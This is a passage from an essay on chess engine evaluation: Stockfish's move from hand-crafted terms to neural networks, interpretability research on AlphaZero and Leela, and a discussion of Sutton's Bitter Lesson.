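These matches isolate the effect of the evaluation far better than AlphaZero's did, because both sides used the same search on the same kind of hardware. *Chess AI* puts the network's speed at about half that of the old evaluation. Both sides had equal time, so the version with the network examined fewer positions, but it still won nearly three times as many games as it lost in the first match. The test may even have understated the network's value, since years of tuning had fitted the search to the old evaluation.

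That same evening, the developers added a change that used the network only when material was fairly balanced and the faster hand-written evaluation otherwise (MJZ1977, 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*). If one side is a queen ahead, it rarely matters whether the score is +900 or +1,100, so the faster method is good enough. Stockfish 12, released in September, used this hybrid. According to its release notes, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost.

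### Deleting the hand-crafted evaluation

The old evaluation stayed in Stockfish for almost three more years, but nobody developed it further. The developers had thought it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* they write that this "did not materialize". They still considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind, but it took up about a quarter of the code and did very little, so they removed it in July 2023.

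The program without the old evaluation played 100,000 games against the program that still had it. It won 24,916, lost 25,592 and drew the rest, a drop of 2.35 ± 1.1 Elo points. Two more tests of the same size gave drops of 1.74 and 1.70 points.

Removing the hand-written evaluation made Stockfish about two Elo points weaker in tests. Both versions used the network for the balanced positions that decide most games. They differed only in positions where one side already had a large material lead, and there the old evaluation helped because it was fast. The two-point difference therefore does not measure the value of seventy years of hand-written chess knowledge or show that the two evaluations were nearly equal.

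Comparing the two evaluations requires one program that uses the network in every position and another that uses the hand-crafted evaluation in every position. The matches of August 2020 did roughly this and showed a gap of about 90 Elo points. The networks then improved while the hand-crafted evaluation did not change, and the developers later put the gap at about 250 points. The weaker program would score about 19 per cent at that gap, compared with 49.7 per cent at a gap of 2.35 points.

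Stockfish was still a strong engine with its old evaluation. Ben Krik, a member of the TalkChess forum, ran Stockfish 16 without its network and estimated in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that it was 30 to 40 points stronger in fast games than the last version before NNUE. He placed it among the top 14 or 15 engines. The evaluation had hardly changed, so most of that gain presumably came from a better search.

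Krik's test used the classical evaluation in Stockfish 16, which came out on 30 June 2023, so the removal must have come later. *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023) dates it to 11 July, and Stockfish's own notes list it under version 16.1. The Chess Programming Wiki instead attributes it to Stockfish 16.

#### A change that would have failed the usual test

In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion on the project's website, one contributor complained that the removal would have failed if the developers had tested it like any other simplification. The results support this. The standard test for a simplification compares a loss of 1.75 points with a gain of 0.25. On the adjusted scale that Fishtest uses for those limits, the three results were losses of 4.62, 3.72 and 3.95. The maintainers judged that a much shorter program was worth losing a couple of Elo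 points.

Stockfish's developers also hoped to recover the strength lost by deleting the hand-written evaluation, using something faster than the main network. In September 2023 Nicolet added a function that only counts material, to save time in lopsided positions. This was a tiny part of what the developers had deleted, although one forum member announced that the old evaluation was back. Version 16.1 then added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. A participant in the project's discussion noted that this network did the old evaluation's remaining job and gained more Elo.

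Another forum member illustrated a weakness of the hybrid by comparing two copies of Stockfish that had the same search. In the test position, White was a bishop and two pawns down but had attacking chances. The copy with the old evaluation took 38 seconds to reach a depth of 24 plies, chose to capture a knight with the queen, and evaluated the position as lost for White. The copy that used only the network reached the same depth in three seconds, chose a rook move, and evaluated the position as level. The forum member picked the example himself, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it does show that a material shortcut can fail when one side is far behind in material but has real compensation.

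### An evaluation that players could read

Some players objected to the removal of the hand-written evaluation for reasons other than playing strength. In Soszynski's thread on TalkChess, amchess, the developer of the Stockfish-based engine ShashChess, called it "a very bad idea". He argued that the old evaluation was already better than any human player, and that its dozen or so main elements matched those in strategy books. A programmer could switch off king safety or space and get an opponent that played like a person who didn't understand that part of the game. Stockfish's own handicap setting only made random errors more frequent as the chosen rating went down.

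He also thought that players could learn by comparing the two evaluations. A familiar principle probably explained a move that scored well in both, but the books could not explain one that scored well only in the network's. He called the network a black box with unknown factors and weights.

Anyone can download the network's weights, but people don't know what the weights mean. When Stockfish misjudged a knight sacrifice in one of Tsvetkov's games, jhellis3 could break the score down and find that the king safety term was responsible. Nobody can do this with the network's 512 totals, because no total has a name and each one depends on many pieces.

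syzygy (2023), another member of the forum, answered that the old evaluation was a lot of code to maintain and that official Stockfish had never let users adjust its terms. Anyone who wanted to do so already needed a modified version, and the author of a modified version could simply keep the old code. He agreed that there was room for weaker and more adjustable engines: "It is just not the goal of Stockfish to be that engine." He later added that it would be hard to justify spending Fishtest's computing time on an evaluation that no longer made Stockfish stronger.

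This answers the practical complaint fairly well, and amchess (2023) kept the old evaluation in ShashChess for its handicap mode. But until July 2023 anyone could turn off the network in official Stockfish and play against the hand-crafted evaluation alone, and ordinary users lost that option. A hand-crafted evaluation also becomes less useful for explaining the strongest engine's moves if nobody maintains it alongside that engine.

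The old evaluation was also harder to learn from than the familiar names of its terms suggested. The weights came from automatic tuning and mass testing, and some terms probably made up for errors elsewhere. A player could see that "space" had contributed half a pawn to a score, which is more detail than the network offers, but a strong player might not have given the same reason.

### What people still choose

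Stockfish 17.1 was released in 2025 and version 18 in January 2026. *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (VandeVondele, 2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026. People no longer write values for chess features, but they still decide what the network receives as input, how large it is, and what it learns from.

#### Attacks between pieces

The largest change to the inputs came in November 2025. Until then, the network received only the positions of the pieces. A rook on d1 attacks a pawn on d7 only if nothing stands between them, but the first layer adds up a separate contribution from each piece, so the network had to compute such relations in its few small later layers. The developers added "threat inputs", which encode attacks directly. *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes them as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second.

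If White's rook moves from d1 to d7 in the rook position, two of these inputs switch on, because the rook now attacks the pawns on c7 and f7. A person decided that attacks matter enough to have their own inputs, just as the old evaluation's programmers had given threats their own group of terms. But with the network, nobody decides how many points an attack on a pawn is worth.

The work took more than half a year, and the main discussion ran to over 11,000 messages. Three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, had already adopted similar threat inputs. Stockfish's test results correspond to gains of about 2 Elo points in fast games, 4 in slower ones and 7 in very slow ones. These figures are rough, because a test that stops as soon as a change passes tends to exaggerate the gain. Stockfish's notes for version 18 describe the threat inputs as a way for the engine to "see" threatened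 pieces more naturally.

Some of the network's threat inputs later proved unnecessary. In February 2026, sscg13 removed the inputs for attacks on kings, which made the network 13 megabytes smaller and saved about 0.8 updates per move (*Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*). The change passed the tests for simplifications. These inputs probably added little because an attack on the enemy king is a check, and Stockfish doesn't evaluate positions in which a king is in check. They also covered pieces that "guard" their own king, like a rook on d1 with the king on g1, but guarding a king is meaningless because it can't be captured. The next version dropped every threat input that involved a king (Esparza, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*).

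#### Blocked pawns again

In April 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (anematode, 2026) added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns. Each input is active only if a pawn has another pawn directly in front of it. The French Defence position used earlier for Stockfish's space term has two such pairs.

The old space term had counted these same blocked pawns, and Tsvetkov had tried to base a rule for closed positions on them. His rule had to specify how much to reduce the score for each number of blocked pawns. The new inputs only mark which pawns are blocked, and training determines how that affects the score, given everything else on the board. The inputs passed both tests, with a gain of about 1.4 points over 123,756 slower games. Programmers of two other engines, Stormphrax and Reckless, had had similar ideas. Version 19 added more inputs for pairs of pawns.

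#### Size, speed and training

A larger network usually judges positions better but takes longer, so developers still face the trade-off between knowledge and speed that Schaeffer and Marsland had studied in Phoenix. In February 2026 the Stockfish developers doubled one layer from 16 numbers to 32. The new version failed the fast test after 189,184 games, in which it won only 14 more than it lost, and then passed the slower test after 37,902 games (Stockfish, 2026). Testing would normally have ended with the first failure, but the developers gave more weight to the slower games.

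In May 2026, anematode removed Stockfish's smaller network (*Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*), although the removal had failed a very slow test against the usual limits. According to Stockfish's notes for version 19, the removal made the engine stronger in positions that the small network had evaluated poorly.

People also still adjust the network's output. Four days after the old evaluation was removed, Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716*, brought back a correction that scales the network's score according to how many pawns are on the board. Xu chose to use the pawn count, and automatic tuning set four of the seven numbers involved. In version 18 the developers refined another correction, which changes the network's scores during a game when the search keeps finding them wrong in similar positions. They credit this and other search improvements with better judgement of fortresses, positions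 in which the weaker side can't be broken down. Rybka had lost to Nakamura in 2008 because it couldn't recognise that kind of position.

Training involves many more decisions, including which positions to use, which engine should score them, and how much the game's result should count. In August 2026, tony switched to a different method of adjusting the weights during training, which produced a slightly slower network with better judgement (*Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026). Developers can test the resulting networks by playing games, but they have much less guidance in choosing the data. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes programmers' suggestions for building a good dataset as vague, with "no explanation for why those techniques work".

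## Searching trained networks for human chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written features, so researchers could use its network to test the old evaluation terms, such as mobility, king safety and space. The network might have learned to compute something like these terms if they matter in chess itself, but it might contain nothing similar if they were only approximations that suited human programmers.

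### Looking for Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, took many of their test concepts from Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat in 2017. Stockfish 8 can output a separate score for each group of terms, such as mobility or king safety, along with the total. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. Each concept was defined in code, so a computer could calculate its value in 100,000 positions from human games without a chess player having to label them.

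The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square. A linear probe is a weighted sum that tries to recover a concept from the numbers in one layer:

concept ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the layer's numbers. A computer finds the weights and the constant b that best fit the 100,000 positions, and the network stays unchanged. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which are 2, 0 and 1 in a position where White's mobility lead is 5, and 1, 4 and 0 where it is 2. Weights of 2, 0 and 1, with b equal to 0, fit both positions. If the numbers in a new position are 3, 1 and 2, the probe predicts a lead of 8, and the researchers can compare that with the value Stockfish calculates. They also penalised large weights, which left most of the 16,384 numbers out of each probe and made it less likely to fit accidental patterns.

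They tested each probe on 30,000 other positions and scored most of them by r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers fitted a new probe for every concept, at every layer, in versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives these results for the trained network:

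| Concept | How well a probe could predict it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Better and better through the whole network |
| Whether a player can capture the enemy queen | Well |
| Stockfish 8's score for threats | Less well, with a peak in the early layers and then a sharp drop |
| Stockfish 8's score for imbalance | Best in an early layer, then a sharp drop |
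| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Poorly in every layer |

Most probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. In the trained network, probe accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Probes that used the raw position or an untrained network did much worse, so the network had learned to compute something related to many of these concepts.

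An r² of 0.75 is limited evidence of positional judgement, though, because it means the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of the scores. If Stockfish's scores usually lie about 200 centipawns from their average, the probe is usually wrong by about 100, which is more than most positional terms are worth. A probe could therefore do well on the total score mainly by tracking material. The separate probes for mobility and king safety are better evidence, and their accuracy also rose sharply around 32,000 steps.

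In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to allow for this, because its search follows captures to the end before scoring. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the pending capture. These errors came from the different ways the two programs divide work between search and evaluation, though they could look like a disagreement about chess.

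McGrath and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from a weighted sum of hand-written terms. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the fitted piece values were close to those in beginners' books after 128,000 training steps. When they used six of Stockfish's terms, material became important first, and the weights for king safety, threats and mobility grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. The weight for imbalance ended up near zero. The results for space are less clear. In the 2021 version of the paper, space emerged late and had a low weight, but in the 2022 version, which uses three training runs, space and material are the first two terms with a statistically detectable effect, at 2,000 steps.

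Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, looked at games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these figures. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps evaluated material much better than the one at 16,000, and that the version at 64,000 improved mainly in king safety. His descriptions agree fairly well with the fitted weights. He could describe in general terms what the network had learned, but a programmer would still need to know how it evaluated king safety.

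### What a probe can't establish

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only tends to accompany the concept. For example, files are more likely to be open when few pawns remain, so a probe could predict open files better than chance from a layer that encoded only the number of pawns. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection of human games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the number of pawns would be related to open files in the same way there.

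Even if a layer contains the concept, later layers may not use it. McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's imbalance score from early layers but not from the last of the 20, and the score had almost no weight in their model of AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may have used the information for an intermediate step, or it may have computed something else related to imbalance.

The obvious test is to change the concept and see whether the network's output changes. This is difficult on the board because adding or removing a piece alters many concepts at once. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the numbers inside the network. McGrath and colleagues warned, however, that this may produce combinations that never occur in normal use, in which case the network's response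 might mean little.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The poor results for pawn concepts don't prove that AlphaZero ignored pawn structure, and it would be surprising if such a strong player did. A pawn concept may depend on many squares, and the penalty on weights discourages a probe from using numbers from all of them. The network might also combine the information in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

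### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people might not have, and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them. They described the work first in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and then in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

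They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest with worse lines from the same search. They defined a concept as a list of weights, v, for the numbers in one layer. The weighted sum had to be at least as high at every step of the best line as at the same step of a worse one:

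v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's numbers after t steps of the better and the worse line. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so the computer selected the one with the smallest total size, in which most weights are zero. If the best line steadily gave White's bishop more room and the worse lines didn't, the weights might pick out the bishop's mobility. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. In both cases, the method produced a list of weights but didn't identify the concept they represented.

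Most of these lists were useless, and the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this weaker "student" on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. "New" here means only that a concept fitted the collection of AlphaZero's games better than the collection of human games, so a grandmaster might still recognise it.

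The four players, who included current and former world champions, each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
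|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

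Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes across the 13 concepts (eight gains, three ties and two losses) add up to 11. By the usual calculation, the standard error must then be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The players probably improved, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

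The experiment had no control group, so the reason they improved is also unclear. The puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the natural move was often wrong. A player who noticed this could score better by looking for stranger moves, without learning any concept. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely to affect top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

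The student networks did have a control group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less than the students trained on examples of a concept. In a similar test, each of the four grandmasters could have studied the solutions for two concepts and then solved new puzzles for those two and for two others. A larger gain on the concepts they had studied would have been evidence that the grandmasters learned something specific.

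In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king. White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

That explains the moves quite well, but it was much harder to explain what this puzzle had in common with the others for the same concept. The researchers' description is roughly that White uses tactical threats against weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description fits a great deal of good chess, and a programmer couldn't turn it into a test. Yet the grandmaster who studied the concept went from none out of four to two out of four.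 If that gain was real, the grandmaster learned from examples a concept that nobody had managed to define.

### Changing what happens inside Leela

Later researchers have mostly studied Leela Chess Zero. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and process the 64 squares much as a language model processes words. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes one version with 15 layers and about 109 million weights.

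Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move this kind of network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In one position with a mate in two, the network favoured captures in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. It chose the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. In 8,648 other positions, a middle layer chose the right move but the final layers replaced it. Most of the correct moves were part of a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

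The researchers suspected that the late layers gave too much weight to safety. They measured how strongly each layer favoured concepts such as king safety and threats, then altered the network's internal numbers to counteract the preference for safety. This restored the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the positions. Because the alteration changed the moves, the network was using something closely related to king safety, whereas a successful probe would have shown only that king safety was detectable. But the alteration may have affected other things too, as McGrath and colleagues had warned.

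Safe moves are usually right, but the late layers apparently favoured them even in positions where they were wrong. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of these positions it rated the correct move above the one the network chose.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched a Leela network for concepts without starting from a list of human ones. They trained replacements for the network's parts and kept only a few units active at a time in each replacement, because the network's original numbers tend to mix several meanings. They then looked at the squares where each unit was most active, guessed what it detected, and wrote a rule to check the guess.

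One unit was active on enemy knights and nowhere else. Another, which comes close to the idea behind Deep Blue's rook feature, marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, even if up to two pieces are in the way. This rule held in 98.3 per cent of the cases where the unit was active, but the unit was active in only 39.5 per cent of the cases that fitted the rule. Lin and colleagues think low figures like this often mean the network makes finer distinctions than their rule does. The unit differs from Deep Blue's feature because it concerns a short-term threat to the king, whereas Benjamin wanted Deep Blue to give credit for a rook that might not become active for many moves.

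To test whether the network used these units, the researchers took a position where White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. Black had a rook on f7, but a knight on g7 blocked it from defending h7. When they copied the activity of a unit for "defended by an enemy rook" from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the unit influences the choice of move in that position.

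Most of the units that Lin and colleagues could explain detect pieces, moves, captures and direct threats. Programmers could already define these features, which are closer to tactics than to positional judgement. Some units remained unexplained, and language models couldn't name them reliably even when given the board and the active squares.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested more positional concepts, including control of the centre and well-supported knights, in a different chess transformer with 270 million weights. They detected these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, and concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues, who found a similar drop for threats and imbalance, had suggested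 less dramatically that a network may use a concept early and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. A separate measure of central control may no longer be useful in the deep layers, where the network is choosing a move.

### Asking language models to explain

A language model can turn an engine's output into fluent sentences, but they may be false. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that models often put pieces on the wrong squares, invent threats or suggest illegal moves. The paper proposes splitting a commentary into single claims and checking as many as possible with chess software. This works well for a claim such as "the knight on f6 is pinned", but helps much less with "White's rook is well placed", because there is no agreed test for it.

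A language model's comment on a chess engine's move may be true without giving the reason the engine chose it. For example, the comment that a rook move controls the a-file could be correct even if the network chose the move for some other reason. Some researchers try to reduce this gap by connecting the language model to the chess network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a model that chooses moves and explains them in words. It also describes earlier work that supplied a language model with concepts extracted from a chess network. A direct connection gives the language model better information, but its explanations still need independent testing.

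*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether a player who reads it can follow the engine's strategy. In its method, an engine finds the important lines and a language model describes them. The paper quotes a remark that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". The explanation doesn't have to match the network's internal calculation, just as a good chess teacher doesn't have to report exactly what happens in his brain.

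By that standard, people can put part of a machine's positional judgement into words. They can name many of the factors in it, and they can often explain why an engine's line works once they have seen it. None of these studies has produced a verbal rule that could replace the network's evaluation, and the one experiment with grandmasters used examples to teach them.

Researchers face some of the same difficulty Friedel did when he questioned Browne about space, but they can give a network millions of positions, change one number inside it and see which move it then chooses. So far, these methods have helped most with concepts researchers already knew how to define.

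## Does this history show that hand-coded knowledge fails?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Chess is his first example. He bases the lesson on four observations:

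1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops producing gains and can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same computer, in which case adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available.

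By a rough estimate, faster hardware alone can add about 50 rating points a year to a chess program. If a computer doubles in speed every two years and an extra ply takes about 5.5 times the work, the program gains one ply roughly every five years, and Thompson estimated that each ply is worth 250 points. The king safety routine in Phoenix gained about 23 points in its match, which faster hardware would have added in less than six months. All of Phoenix's added routines together gained 676 points, equal to about 13 years of hardware improvement.

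However, the programmer doesn't have to choose, because the faster computer can also run the version with king safety. The routine loses its value only if deeper search makes it redundant or it gets in the way of something better. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they conflict in practice, because time spent on one can't be spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge makes a program harder to scale up.

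### What beat Kasparov

Sutton writes that the methods that beat Kasparov in 1997 "were based on massive, deep search", and that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed because they had relied on human understanding of the game. He concedes that learning did not play a big role in Deep Blue, so the match can support only the part of his argument about search.

Other writers describe the match in much the same way. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it a success of brute force but also mentions Deep Blue's 8,000 evaluation features. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) credits massive computation rather than rules from human experts, yet it also describes Deep Blue as an expert rule-based system.

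Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, wrote that its success "was not the result of any one factor", and they considered the evaluation function as critical as the search. After the 1996 match they decided that the search was good enough. They estimated that the full machine used its chips at only about 12 per cent efficiency in quiet positions and 8 per cent in tactical ones, so its 480 chips did the work of roughly 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones. Rather than try to recover some of that lost computation, they left the code that divided the search among the chips largely alone and worked on the evaluation.

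Hsu put chess knowledge ahead of speed when designing the new chip because "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." In 1984, David Levy played four games against Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer. Hsu considered them comparable in strength, but Levy won every game by exploiting the program's typical weaknesses. Kasparov did something similar at the end of the 1996 match.

But the 1997 machine was also roughly twice as fast as its predecessor, mainly because it had 480 chips instead of 216. The team changed speed and knowledge together, so comparing the two matches can't show how much either contributed. The ten games with a slowed chip are better evidence that Deep Blue's strength came from more than speed, though they can't separate the effect of its evaluation from that of its search.

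Deep Blue's search also contained human ideas about chess, even if search itself is a general method. The team designed it to follow forcing lines much further than others, partly because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who clearly looked deeper than the machine. Later programs became more selective still. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) calls Deep Blue "probably the last brute-force searcher" and says that programmers spent years adjusting their selective methods by hand.

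Sutton could have found a better example in the 1970s. The Northwestern programmers switched to searching every move in 1973, and Hsu describes all modern chess programs as clones, in one way or another, of their Chess 4.5. By 1997 deep search had been the usual approach for about two decades, and Sutton doesn't name anyone in his dismayed majority, so it is unclear who they were. At least one AI researcher of the time saw value in the 1997 result. DeCoste argued in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that it provided a baseline for judging whether more complex methods were justified.

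### Whether the old evaluation reached a limit

Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" is too strong. Phoenix often seemed to play better without its pawn structure routine, and Stockfish's developers tested sensible ideas that did not make the engine stronger.

His claim that such knowledge eventually stops producing gains has more support. In Stockfish's last years with a hand-crafted evaluation, some improvements gained only one or two points, whereas the first network added about 90.

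But slow progress can still add up. Twenty changes a year worth two points each would improve a program by 40 points a year, if the gains added together. Developers were still finding useful terms more than two decades after Deep Blue's victory. It is hard to say how much the evaluation itself improved over that period, because search and hardware improved too.

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says that hand-written evaluation was limited by its designers' combined chess mastery, which seems doubtful for Stockfish. Its developers accepted a term because it won games, and automatic tuning found values that few people would have worked out. A likelier limit was that somebody had to define each feature before a computer could test it or adjust its weight.

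#### Evidence from shogi

Shogi offers some evidence that hand-written evaluation delayed the use of machine learning in chess. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, reports that shogi programs with hand-adjusted evaluations had reached amateur level at best. In 2005 Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, wrote a shogi program called Bonanza in his spare time. Its main features were combinations of three pieces that included at least one king. This gave it 50 million weights, far too many to set by hand, so Hoki fitted them to about five million moves from 50,000 professional games.

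Bonanza won the computer shogi championship in 2006, and most later shogi programs copied its method. The small networks that Stockfish adopted in 2020 also came from shogi. Chess programmers may have been slower to turn to learning because their hand-written evaluations already worked so well, as Sutton would predict. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Deep Thought's team had tried fitting weights to grandmaster games in the 1980s, with limited success, and shogi differs from chess in other ways.

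When Stockfish adopted a network, the old evaluation helped to train it. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that researchers could always start with human knowledge and scale up later, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the knowledge approach. Stockfish is a counterexample to "always", because its developers later switched to data from a self-taught network and deleted the old evaluation. Deleting it still fits Sutton's view that learning works better in the end.

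### Two readings of what changed

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. Go fits Sutton's argument better than chess does, because decades of work had failed to produce a good hand-written evaluation for it. Strong players said that a position had "good shape", but programmers couldn't write a test for it.

That year, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo had captured something very like this intuition. Its network first learned to predict the moves of good human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. He wrote that Deep Blue had searched with a function that "mostly expressed existing chess knowledge". Nielsen saw the important advance as a program's new ability to acquire a sense of good positions that nobody had managed to write down.

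The economist Igami explains the change by how people set a model's numbers. Economists "calibrate" a model when they choose its numbers by hand until it behaves acceptably, and "estimate" it when they fit the numbers to data. Igami calls Deep Blue's evaluation, a weighted sum like Shannon's, a calibrated value function because people set the weights. Bonanza's evaluation was also a weighted sum, but Hoki estimated the weights from professional games. AlphaGo's developers went further and used a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

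Both accounts simplify Deep Blue. Igami says the team manually adjusted each of 8,150 numbers without statistical analysis, but a program calculated groups of related values, and the team used expert games to train the weights for pawn shelter. Some of the 8,150 numbers covered impossible situations, such as a pawn on the first rank. But Campbell and colleagues confirm that people created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights, so "calibrated" is a fair description. Nielsen calls the knowledge "existing", but Hsu says the machine sometimes behaved so strangely that the team had to add knowledge chess books didn't cover.

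Igami's comparison is useful because people contribute to an evaluation both by choosing its features and by setting their weights. Hoki had a program set the weights but still chose the features himself, as Österlund did in chess with Texel. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, people no longer had to define its chess features one by one.

Igami reports that AlphaGo's deep network predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves in games it had not trained on, compared with 27 per cent for a simpler model without a deep network. This supports Nielsen's claim that the network had captured patterns in strong players' choices. Nielsen cautioned that "intuition" covers many different mental activities and that a network might handle some of them badly. He also noted that AlphaGo had needed 150,000 human games. AlphaZero soon removed the need for human games, but it had to play a huge number of games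 against itself.

### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of eliminating it. For example, people designed the structure that lets many image-labelling networks recognise an object anywhere in a picture without learning it separately for each position. People also choose the training data and decide what the labels mean. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work. Stockfish's networks fit his description, since people still choose their inputs and training data.

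Sutton had partly allowed for this objection. He wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which is the kind of design Brooks had in mind. They disagree mainly about how much this sort of knowledge counts. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test, that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Stockfish's inputs for attacks pass this test fairly well, because training can give an unhelpful input almost no influence. The old evaluation's bonus for a rook on an open file was less flexible. It applied even if the rook couldn't get anywhere along the file, so other terms or the search had to correct it.

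Brooks also wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including data, energy and human effort. The 90-point gain in Stockfish doesn't account for the resources used to train the network. But the hand-crafted evaluation also took years of programmers' time and test games on hundreds of volunteers' computers. A fair comparison would have to count the resources used for both.

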